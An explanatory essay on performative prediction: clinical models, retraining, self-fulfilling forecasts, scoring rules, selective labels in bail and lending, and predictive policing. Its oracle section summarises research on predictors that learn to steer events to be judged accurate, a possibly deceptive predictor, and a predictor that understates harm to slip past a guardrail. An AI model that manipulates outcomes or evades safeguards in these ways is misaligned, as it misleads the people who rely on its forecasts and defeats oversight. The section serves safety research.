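In the radiotherapy example, a hospital could catch the harm by also checking calibration. The model still forecasts 50% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% of them survive. Its forecasts add up to 120 survivors, but only 90 patients survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model is calibrated on the old records and remains calibrated after deployment, then for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on the predicted outcome. Calibration on the old records means that each group's forecast equals its old outcome rate. The model hasn't changed, so calibration after deployment means that the same forecast also equals the new rate. The old and new rates must therefore be equal, which can happen only if the group's treatment didn't change or the change made no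 difference.

A weaker version holds for a model with any number of features. If the mix of patients stays the same, the forecasts add up to the same total before and after the model is put into use. If that total matches the number of outcomes both times, the number of outcomes has not changed. Individual patients may still have done better or worse. Suppose a forecast of 50% covers two equally common kinds of patient, and using the model raises survival to 60% in one and lowers it to 40% in the other. The forecast is still calibrated. The original theorem excludes this case only because, with a single yes-or-no feature, each forecast applies to only one kind of patient.

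The theorem shows that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment had no effect on the outcome it predicts. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far. A model that led the centre to treat only fast tumours would stay perfectly calibrated at 70% and 50%, and it would spare 100 patients the side effects of a treatment that would not have helped them.

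Calibration also doesn't show a doctor what a treatment does. *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes a decision-maker who reasons correctly from a perfectly calibrated forecast and makes a worse choice because of it. A patient's own features would lead to an outcome of 1 on a scale where higher is better. One unit of treatment adds 1, and past patients received one unit on average, so the correct forecast is 2. The decision-maker first expects the treatment to help, but wrongly believes that the average past treatment was one unit below the treatment scale's zero point rather than one unit above it. Given that belief, a forecast of 2 implies that each unit of treatment lowers the outcome by 1, so the decision-maker withholds it. If the decision-maker learns the true average, the same forecast implies that each unit raises the outcome by 1, and the patient gets the treatment.

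### How retraining hides the harm

In the two-group setting, any model whose use changes the predicted outcome must lose calibration, whether it helps or harms patients. The sepsis model predicts a rate of 40% for high-risk patients, but the observed rate is 15%. The radiotherapy model predicts 50% for patients with fast tumours, but the observed rate is 20%. Both look like drift to a monitoring team, which is likely to retrain the models.

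For the radiotherapy model, retraining removes the only warning sign:

| | Before deployment | Original model in use | Retrained model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast survival, slow / fast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 50% | 70% / 20% |
| Actual survival, slow / fast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 20% | 70% / 20% |
| Overall survival | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Calibrated? | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
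| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.185 |

The retrained model is calibrated, and its AUC and Brier score are better than those of the original model before deployment. Its forecast for fast tumours is even further below the 60% threshold, so those patients still get no radiotherapy. Each later round of retraining will produce the same model. The deaths did not affect the Brier score, since a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

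Balcarcel and colleagues describe how this could happen in intensive care. ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, is expensive and often causes complications, so a hospital might refuse it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. In their example, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 forecasts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital refuses ECMO to such patients, and they die. The next model, trained on the records from those years, forecasts 0%. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the records would not show the improvement, because no transplant patient received the treatment.

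*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor forecast. This can help where doctors sometimes override the model, but if every doctor follows it, there are no such patients to learn from.

### Performative stability

A model that survives its own retraining is "performatively stable", a term from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. A loss ℓ, such as the squared error behind the Brier score, measures how wrong a forecast is. A model θ* is stable if

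θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, with the cases Z drawn from D(θ*).

A model is stable if, after someone deploys it and collects the records that follow, no other model fits those records better. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces".

A better model may exist all the same, because a different model would have led to different data. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its loss on the data that it brings about itself:

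PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal. "Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to show that this model need not be the stable one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecast of 60% produces heads 62% of the time. Retraining moves the forecast to 62%, which produces heads 62.4% of the time, and the process settles at the stable forecast of 62.5%. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, although heads then comes up only 63.3% of the time. This forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

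That preference for predictable outcomes can favour a model that leads to more deaths. If the cancer centre had set its threshold at 40% instead of 60%, the original model's 50% forecast for fast tumours would have kept everyone on radiotherapy. Half of the fast group would have survived, as forecast, and retraining would have left the model unchanged. But a model that forecasts 20% for fast tumours is also stable at this threshold, because those patients then go without treatment and 20% of them survive. Overall survival is 60% with the first model and 45% with the second, yet each model's forecasts match its own records. The second model is also performatively optimal when measured by the Brier score, at 0.185 against 0.23, because outcomes are easier to forecast in a group where 80% die than in one where half do.

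The framework allows any loss, and one that counted deaths would reverse the ranking of the two models, but developers normally train models to minimise prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data and the loss meets certain conditions. A treatment threshold breaks the first requirement, since a whole group can lose treatment when its forecast slips from 41% to 39%. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that stable models can be far from optimal. The optimal model is also only the best among models. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework has no case in which people use no model, so it cannot define the effect of deploying one.

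In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a recommendation system starts with unbiased estimates of what users like and keeps retraining on their responses. Each positive decision by the system raises the probability of a positive response by 20%, and each negative decision lowers it by 20%. After about 10,000 steps, the estimates look right when checked against the recorded responses, but they have settled about 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for the other, compared with what the users really like.

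### Repeated updating of a successful warning

Retraining causes a different problem when the system was helping. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that prognostic models would become "victims of their own success", because the treatment they prompt weakens the link between risk factors and outcomes. They proposed modelling the treatment along with the outcome. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied the same year in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*. They argued that this was not enough, because doctors need an estimate of the patient's risk without treatment, which requires causal methods with their own assumptions. Without that estimate, a model can rate high-risk patients as low-risk, and updating a successful model makes the error worse.

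*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) turns the warning into a mathematical model and illustrates it with influenza. A risk assessment shows that flu is dangerous, so most people get vaccinated and there is little flu the following season. A new assessment based on that season then suggests that nobody needs the vaccine.

In their model, each period brings new patients from the same population. Doctors act more strongly on higher scores, and stronger action lowers risk. At the end of each period, an analyst replaces the score with a new one fitted only to that period's records. Even if every score perfectly fits the records it was fitted to, one of two things happens.

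The score may converge as it is repeatedly updated. Suppose a patient's risk is 40% without any action, and doctors' response lowers it by half the score. The first score is 40%, which brings the actual risk down to 20%. The next score is therefore 20%, so doctors do less and the risk rises to 30%. The risk is then 25%, then 27.5%, and eventually settles at 26.7%. At that point the score is stable and correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors respond to it, but patients did better under the first score, which overstated their risk by 20 points and prompted more treatment. A hospital with limited staff might not be able to sustain that much treatment, so Liley and colleagues ask which score prevents the most bad outcomes within a fixed budget. They give a counterexample showing that repeated updating does not always lead to that score.

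The score may also never settle. If, near the balance point, each extra point of score removes more than a point of risk, the score ends up swinging between two values. For a simple example, suppose doctors treat sepsis patients early only when the forecast is above 20%. The original model forecasts 40% for the high-risk half, doctors treat them early, and 15% develop low blood pressure. The retrained model forecasts 15%, doctors stop treating early, and the rate returns to 40%. The next model forecasts 40% again. Across all patients, the rate alternates between 12.5% and 25%, and each model perfectly fits the previous period's records.

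Better statistical methods don't solve this. Liley and colleagues give an example in which the fitting procedure improves from one period to the next but the score's measured performance gets worse, which could persuade a hospital to reject a real improvement. They also consider keeping the old score in use and adding the new one, so that doctors respond to the first score and then to whatever risk remains. Doctors then use the new score under the same conditions in which the analyst fitted it. But the cost of treatment can grow without limit, and in some of their simulations the scores behaved chaotically. A simpler remedy is to train each new score on a group of patients for whom no score is used, but those patients then don't benefit from the score.

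Simulations based on hospital records give similar results. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) describes one by Akhil Vaid and colleagues that used 130,000 critical-care admissions. A model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after retraining, so it raised more false alarms. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews a study of another intensive-care database in which repeated updates could raise the rate of false alarms while the AUC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone, probably because the older records include patients the model had not yet affected.

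Regulators' plans for AI in medicine do not fully address this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency provides for monitoring mainly predictive performance after deployment. Liley and colleagues call an earlier American proposal to allow updates under such monitoring "potentially seriously flawed".

### Where the theorems stop

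The theorems prove that a harmful model can pass an accuracy check, but they don't show how often that happens. The simulation by van Amsterdam and colleagues can't show this either, because the researchers chose the range of treatment effects, and the share of harmful results depends on that choice. The ECMO and radiotherapy cases are thought experiments, so they also can't show how often harm occurs.

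The assumption about earlier treatment is also rarely true. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) states that developers build most prediction models on records in which some patients had already received the treatment in question. The eight-row table then no longer applies, because treatment can change in both groups at once. Suppose doctors used to treat a random half of each group and now treat only patients with a good outlook, whose survival rises from 70% to 80%. In one hospital, survival in the poor-outlook group falls from 35% to 20%. In another, where the treatment does less for that group, it falls from 45% to 40%. The AUC rises in both hospitals, from 0.68 to 0.80 in the first and from 0.63 to 0.71 in the second. But overall survival falls by 2.5 percentage points in the first and rises by 2.5 points in the second.

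A change in the mix of patients can mislead in the same way. If the share of slow tumours at the cancer centre fell from half to a fifth while everyone still got radiotherapy, the AUC would drop from 0.60 to 0.56. Someone who had just introduced the model and relied on the table would take the drop as a sign of benefit.

Most real models use many features and give a continuous range of scores, a case that van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work. The AUC then also depends on how the model ranks patients on the same side of the threshold, so a single group's gain or loss no longer determines whether the AUC rises or falls. Such a model can still cause harm by directing treatment away from the patients who need it most, and its AUC may rise or fall when this happens.

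## Forecasts that make themselves true, and AI systems rewarded for accuracy

A published forecast can influence thousands of people at once, whereas a hospital score influences one patient at a time, through the staff who see it. People's combined reaction to a forecast may determine whether it comes true.

The best-known example is the Last National Bank in the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and within days the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He wrote that such a prophecy perpetuates a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof.

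Merton's real-life case was American trade unions that excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of these workers with little other work, so they did break strikes, and the record seemed to justify the rule. Merton's evidence against the rule was a comparison with industries where unions had admitted Black workers and strikebreaking by them had virtually disappeared.

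*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment. Participants played five rounds of a game in which they took one box or two, and after each round they saw an AI's prediction. The AI followed a fixed policy of always predicting one box or always predicting two. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people who kept seeing a prediction of two boxes increasingly took two. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was learning about the players.

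### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because public forecasts can defeat themselves. But two proofs published in 1954 showed that a public forecast can still come true if it allows for people's reaction to it. Herbert Simon gave one, about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani gave the other in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

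Suppose a radio station forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge. If it forecasts 0%, the real chance is 80%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast keeps enough drivers away to lower the chance by 0.6 points. The reaction curve is

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p,

where p is the forecast and R(p) is the chance of a jam once drivers have heard it. A forecast of 80% leads to a 32% chance, and a forecast of 32% leads to a 61% chance. But a forecast of 50% leads to a chance of exactly 50%. This is a fixed point, a forecast for which R(p) = p.

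Any continuous reaction curve has at least one fixed point, where the forecast equals the real chance. At a forecast of 0%, the real chance cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it cannot be higher. Because the curve has no jumps, the two must be equal somewhere from 0% to 100%.

Real reactions may change abruptly, however. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think the 1954 proofs therefore rarely apply. Suppose drivers ignore any forecast up to 50%, which leaves an 80% chance of a jam, but many avoid the bridge when the forecast is above 50%, which cuts the chance to 20%. No single forecast is then correct. The station could choose at random each day between forecasting 50% and 51%. Jams would occur on about half of all days, roughly matching the average forecast, although the chance on any given day would be 80% or 20%.

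*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that an algorithm can find randomised forecasts of this kind from observed outcomes, however abruptly people react. These forecasts can still be useless. In one example, an event's chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one percentage point below any higher forecast. Randomising between forecasts close to 50% gives calibrated forecasts with a Brier score of 0.25, the worst any forecast could get here. Always forecasting 0% or always forecasting 100% would score 0.01, because the outcome would match the forecast 99% of the time.

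Economists also disagreed about how often a correct public forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that one may not exist even in a well-behaved model economy, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one exists for most self-defeating predictions. Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it, and there may be several.

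### Which fixed point the score favours

Suppose a forecast of a 2% chance of a bank run would reassure depositors just enough to be correct, while a forecast of 99% would cause a panic and also be correct. At a fixed point, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. Lower is better, so the forecast that causes the run scores better. If the reassuring forecast were 0.5% instead, it would score better than the 99% forecast. As at the cancer centre, the score rewards predictable outcomes regardless of how harmful they are.

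As with the biased coin, the best-scoring forecast need not be a fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts bank runs. Its readers' reaction curve is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Working out the expected Brier score along this curve gives:

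| Forecast chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain. That forecast overstates the danger and makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

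When the forecast does influence the event, the expected Brier score is R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p². Setting its derivative to zero shows that the best forecast between 0% and 100% satisfies

p − R(p) = R′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where R′(p) is the slope of the reaction curve, or how much the real chance changes for each point of forecast. The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if the forecast is 50% or has no influence at that point. Otherwise the forecaster gains by shading the forecast, and the gain is larger when people react more strongly.

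Oesterheld and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules have the same problem. Under mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations of 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast's error was typically about the same as putting one probability seven percentage points too high and another seven points too low. Because these were toy models, the results cannot show how large the errors would be in practice.

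For yes-or-no questions, someone who knows the maximum slope of the reaction curve can, in theory, design a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But the rewards for accuracy then vary enormously with the probability. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a narrower yes-or-no model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

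A more practical remedy is repeated retraining, as with the hospital models. Each round adjusts the forecast while treating the latest outcome probabilities as fixed. If the process settles, the final forecast matches the outcome probability, but its value depends on the first forecast. On the newspaper's curve, a first forecast of 59% falls to 10%, and one of 61% rises to 90%. A run can therefore still happen, even though retraining removes the incentive to cause one.

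### Would an AI system steer events to be right?

AI safety researchers have long discussed "oracles", AI systems that answer questions and take no other action. An oracle's answers can still change the world if people act on them. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) explores the worry that a machine rewarded only for accurate predictions would learn to make self-fulfilling ones.

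*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and if a system forecasts a probability between 25% and 75% that it will go up, that becomes the actual probability. The system could forecast 75% whenever the number is below some target and 25% whenever it is above. The number would then hover around the target, and every forecast would be perfectly calibrated. Each forecast would also have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, so the score rewards pushing the number in either direction.

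The main objection is that ordinary training never rewards a system for steering the outcomes it predicts. Developers usually train a predictor on a fixed set of past records, whose outcomes it can't change, so it can reduce its error only by matching them better. This is a good argument about that stage of training, but developers also choose between versions of a system, and that choice may depend on results the system influenced.

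Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a program rewarded for accuracy would influence what it predicts. The program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the intended forecast is zero for each. But if the forecast for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. The higher forecast therefore reduces accuracy now but increases it later.

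Ordinary training passed the test, since each adjustment depended only on the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the higher forecast. Copies that happened to make that forecast had easier numbers to predict, so they scored better and were copied more often, even though the measure of accuracy had not changed.

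A second test shows that this behaviour can arise without selection between copies. A program played a repeated game in which cooperating reduced its current reward but raised its next one. The researchers set it to maximise only the current reward, so it should never have cooperated. With one standard learning method, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The program tended to repeat its last move, so its estimates attributed the reward from cooperating in the previous round to cooperating in the current one.

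In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests more. The audience usually ended up as a single type of reader. The researchers tried moving each copy between separate environments so that it would not benefit from its own influence. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news service. They built the opportunity to influence outcomes into all three simulations, so the results show that training can exploit it, but not how often real systems do.

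Even a predictor with no incentive to steer events can produce harmful output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a model to predict text from a future in which something unlikely and desirable has happened, such as a breakthrough in AI safety. If the model assigns a high probability to a hostile AI having written that text, an accurate prediction will reproduce what the hostile AI would write. The paper also considers the possibility that the predictor is a deceptive agent with its own aims, which a good accuracy record would not rule out.

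### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the reward for influencing events. Their "counterfactual oracle" answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. For a bank-run forecast, it could work like this:

1. The system writes down a probability before anyone knows whether people will see it.
2. A random draw hides a small share of answers, say 5%, from everyone who could act on them.
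3. If the answer stays hidden, the developers wait for the outcome and score the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. If people read the answer, the system gets a fixed reward, whatever happens.

Only hidden forecasts are scored, and a hidden forecast cannot cause a run. The system therefore gets its best score by reporting how likely a run would be if nobody read its forecast.

Suppose that chance is 4%. The system forecasts 4%, but if the newspaper prints the forecast, readers' reactions raise the real chance to 8.3% on the curve above, so the published forecast is wrong by design. People often want this from warnings. A sepsis model trained this way would keep reporting the risk under ordinary care, no matter how many patients its warnings saved. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues, people who ask an oracle about future dangers want self-defeating predictions.

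The hidden answers are a withheld group, like the St. Louis wards whose alerts were not sent, but here they supply the training data. The same random draw could also be a controlled comparison if someone recorded what happened after the published answers.

This design has several limits. If 5% of answers stay hidden, 2,000 questions give only 100 scored forecasts, and users lose 100 answers that might have helped them. The method doesn't suit questions that people will ask only once or whose answers won't be known for decades. Published forecasts can also affect the cases whose forecasts stay hidden. A forecast about one bank may start a panic that spreads to a bank in the hidden group, and the panic could then improve the system's score. A second oracle might also publish an answer to the same question. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) doubts that anyone could build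 just one oracle and keep it isolated.

The scoring also determines only what the system is rewarded for, and training could still produce a system with other aims. Such a system could use its published answers to pursue those aims and accept the fixed reward.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which users read every answer, but the system's own model of the world treats the answers as unread. The answers are only as good as that model, and there are no cases with hidden answers to check it against. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry, which makes elaborate manipulation harder, though a one-word answer can still start a bank run.

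### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals, and could also act as a safeguard on other AI systems. In the newest version of the argument, Bengio and colleagues would train a predictor on a fixed dataset to estimate how probable statements are given that data. No training signal could depend on what happens after people use the predictor's answers. Under this rule, developers also could not choose between versions by their accuracy in use, the kind of selection that caused trouble in Krueger's tests.

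The predictor would still forecast the effects of its own answers, treating publication as an action. It would estimate the chance of a bank run if the newspaper prints 2%, if it prints 99%, and if it prints nothing. Separate software would look for a forecast that remains correct once published. If it found several, it would choose between them using explicit rules that people can inspect. The choice between calm and a run would then rest on a stated judgement about harm, which the Brier score does not measure.

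A guardrail would also block any answer that raises the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the chance of a run is 4% without a forecast, publishing the 99% forecast raises the log-odds by 7.8, while publishing the 2% forecast lowers them. Any limit below 7.8 would block the 99% forecast and allow the 2% forecast.

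But the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so a predictor that consistently understated harm could get past it. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces such a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which training doesn't reward. They measure neither, so the safety claim depends on those arguments.

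Their formal rule against steering also has gaps. In the moving-number example, the rule stops a predictor from drawing the number towards a target on one side of zero, but not towards zero itself. The proof covers a single predictor, and leaves out deliberate misuse and agents that people build on top of the predictor. Records of what happened after publication may enter the dataset for the next predictor. Unlike in naive retraining of hospital models, that dataset would record the published forecast as a possible cause of the outcome, so the next predictor might be able to separate the forecast's effect from other causes.

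To do that well, it needs data on how forecasts affect the events they describe. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small test situations in which a forecast can influence the outcome and adding the results to the training data.

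## Records in which the system decides which outcomes are seen

A prediction system can distort its own record even if its predictions change nobody's behaviour. The main example is selective labels, as with the bank and its rejected applicants. D'Amour points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the outcomes available for judging a new system come from the old system's decisions.

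### Bail decisions

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses bail as its main example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only released defendants can fail to appear in court, so forecasts of failure to appear can be checked only for them.

Suppose a score gives each of 700 released and 300 jailed defendants either a 10% or a 30% chance of failing to appear. The judges didn't have the score, but they saw things missing from the file, such as how a defendant answered questions.

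| Forecast | Released | Released who failed to appear | Jailed | Jailed who would have failed to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| 30% | 200 | 60 (30%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated for released defendants but far too low for jailed defendants, because the judges jailed people who were riskier than their files suggested. A court that trusted the score and released everyone would expect 180 missed court appearances but get 260.

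No real court would have the figures in the last column. If the judges had no such insight, the jailed defendants might also have failed to appear at rates of 10% and 30%, and the court's records would be the same. Without assumptions about the jailed group, the court knows only that the failure rate for all 1,000 defendants is between 11% and 41%.

Analysts often assume that people with the same file have the same risk, whether or not a judge released them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that the outcomes are then "missing at random", a standard problem in statistics, and that outcomes for released defendants can be used to estimate those for jailed defendants with similar files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also covers the harder case in which the judge knows more than the algorithm, and the data may only narrow the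 answer to a range.

The same problem affects credit scores. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that testing lending models on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method, called contraction, that uses differences between judges. Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release far more of them than others. Contraction starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and uses the score to choose which of them to jail hypothetically, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's.

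In a hypothetical court, two judges each see 1,000 defendants:

| Who decides | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 112 |
| Lenient judge, then the score jails the 200 with the highest forecasts | 700 | 90 |

At the same release rate, using the score results in 90 failures to appear, compared with 112 under the strict judge. The comparison uses only recorded outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 200 people who would be jailed under the score.

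The method can't test any policy more lenient than the lenient judge's, because it can't show what would happen if the court released people whom even that judge jailed. It also tests the score only as a way to choose additional people to jail, beyond the 100 the lenient judge jailed. If the most lenient judge has seen few cases, the estimate will be imprecise.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to bail in New York City. Its simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than a contraction result, because the simulations also estimated outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar files. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*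 reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct. That leaves room for improvement, but doesn't show that a particular score would achieve it.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects who gets released but is unrelated to the defendants' risk. This requires that judges decide similar cases differently, and that the assignment is unrelated to anything about the defendants missing from the file. Random assignment guarantees only the second requirement.

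The comparison also assumes that judges affect the outcome only by choosing to release or jail, which is doubtful for bail. Judges can attach supervision to a release or set money bail, and Liu and colleagues point out that a defendant who has paid has a financial reason to return to court. If strict judges set higher bail, the people they release may return more often because of the money, and the comparison would make those judges look better at spotting risk than they are. A randomised trial of a pretrial score avoids this problem.

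Medicine offers fewer natural comparisons of this kind. After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores a model in the usual way on patients whose outcomes are certain, and compares its forecasts for the rest with experts' guesses. This tests the model on patients whose outcomes are uncertain, but if doctors share a mistaken belief about who can recover, a model that repeats their mistake will score well.

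### Retraining on accepted cases

Selective labels do more damage when developers retrain a model on them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. This can happen even when the predictions affect no one.

The proof uses a very simple model, illustrated here with loans. Nine in ten applicants rent their homes, one in ten owns, and all of them would repay. The model has a single weight, which raises the forecast for owners and lowers it for renters by the same amount, and which can't favour renters. The initial forecast is a 51% chance of repayment for owners and 49% for renters, and the bank lends at 50% or above.

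The bank therefore lends only to owners, and they all repay. Retraining on these loans raises the forecast for owners and lowers the forecast for renters until the weight reaches its limit. With a limit of 3, the forecasts end at 95% and 5%. Every loan in the record is consistent with the model, but the model is badly wrong about 90% of applicants. With complete records, retraining would have set both forecasts to 50%, and everyone would have got a loan.

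A more flexible model could raise its forecast for owners and leave the one for renters at 49%. But the bank would still not lend to renters, so it would never learn that 49% was too low.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each rejected applicant a range of plausible repayment rates and training the model against a worst case within that range. For a standard type of model, they prove that one round of this training differs from a round with complete records by at most

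C × E[(1 − O)(u − l)],

where C is a constant, O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, and u and l are the top and bottom of the range. If the bank rejects 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the average is 0.40. If it knows their repayment rates to within 20 percentage points, the average is 0.08, so the limit on the error is five times tighter. In experiments on a lending problem, the method performed almost as well as retraining with everyone's outcomes. The guarantee holds only if the true rates lie within the ranges, and records of accepted applicants alone can't confirm this.

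### Patrols that find crime where they go

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they come across, and those records feed the next set of predictions. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study this loop using an urn model from probability theory.

In the simplest version of the model, one officer patrols one of two areas each day. An urn contains a ball for each past incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each morning someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. The urn gains no ball for the other area, even if a crime happens there.

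If crime is equally common in both areas, the system still does not settle on an equal split of patrols. When it starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in area A is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on chance early in the process.

If the crime rates differ, the result is worse. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. The chance that the next recorded crime is in A is

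n_A × 0.10 / (n_A × 0.10 + n_B × 0.11),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls. With equal numbers this is 47.6%, so A's share of the urn tends to fall. It is below A's current share for any mixture of balls, so the decline never stops. In the long run all patrols go to B, although B has barely more crime.

However, this long-run result can take a very long time to appear. B's count grows roughly in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1. If the two counts start equal, B has nine-tenths of the balls only after A's count has multiplied by about 3.5 billion. The feedback matters in practice when crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records, including the early evidence from the neglected area.

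Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, had already simulated the loop for drug crime in Oakland. They ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used program, on the city's police records. To estimate where drug crime happened, they used a synthetic population based on public health surveys, which don't depend on patrols. As Ensign and colleagues describe it, the predictions moved far from the estimated crime rates and kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. Because this was a simulation, it doesn't show what Oakland's police did.

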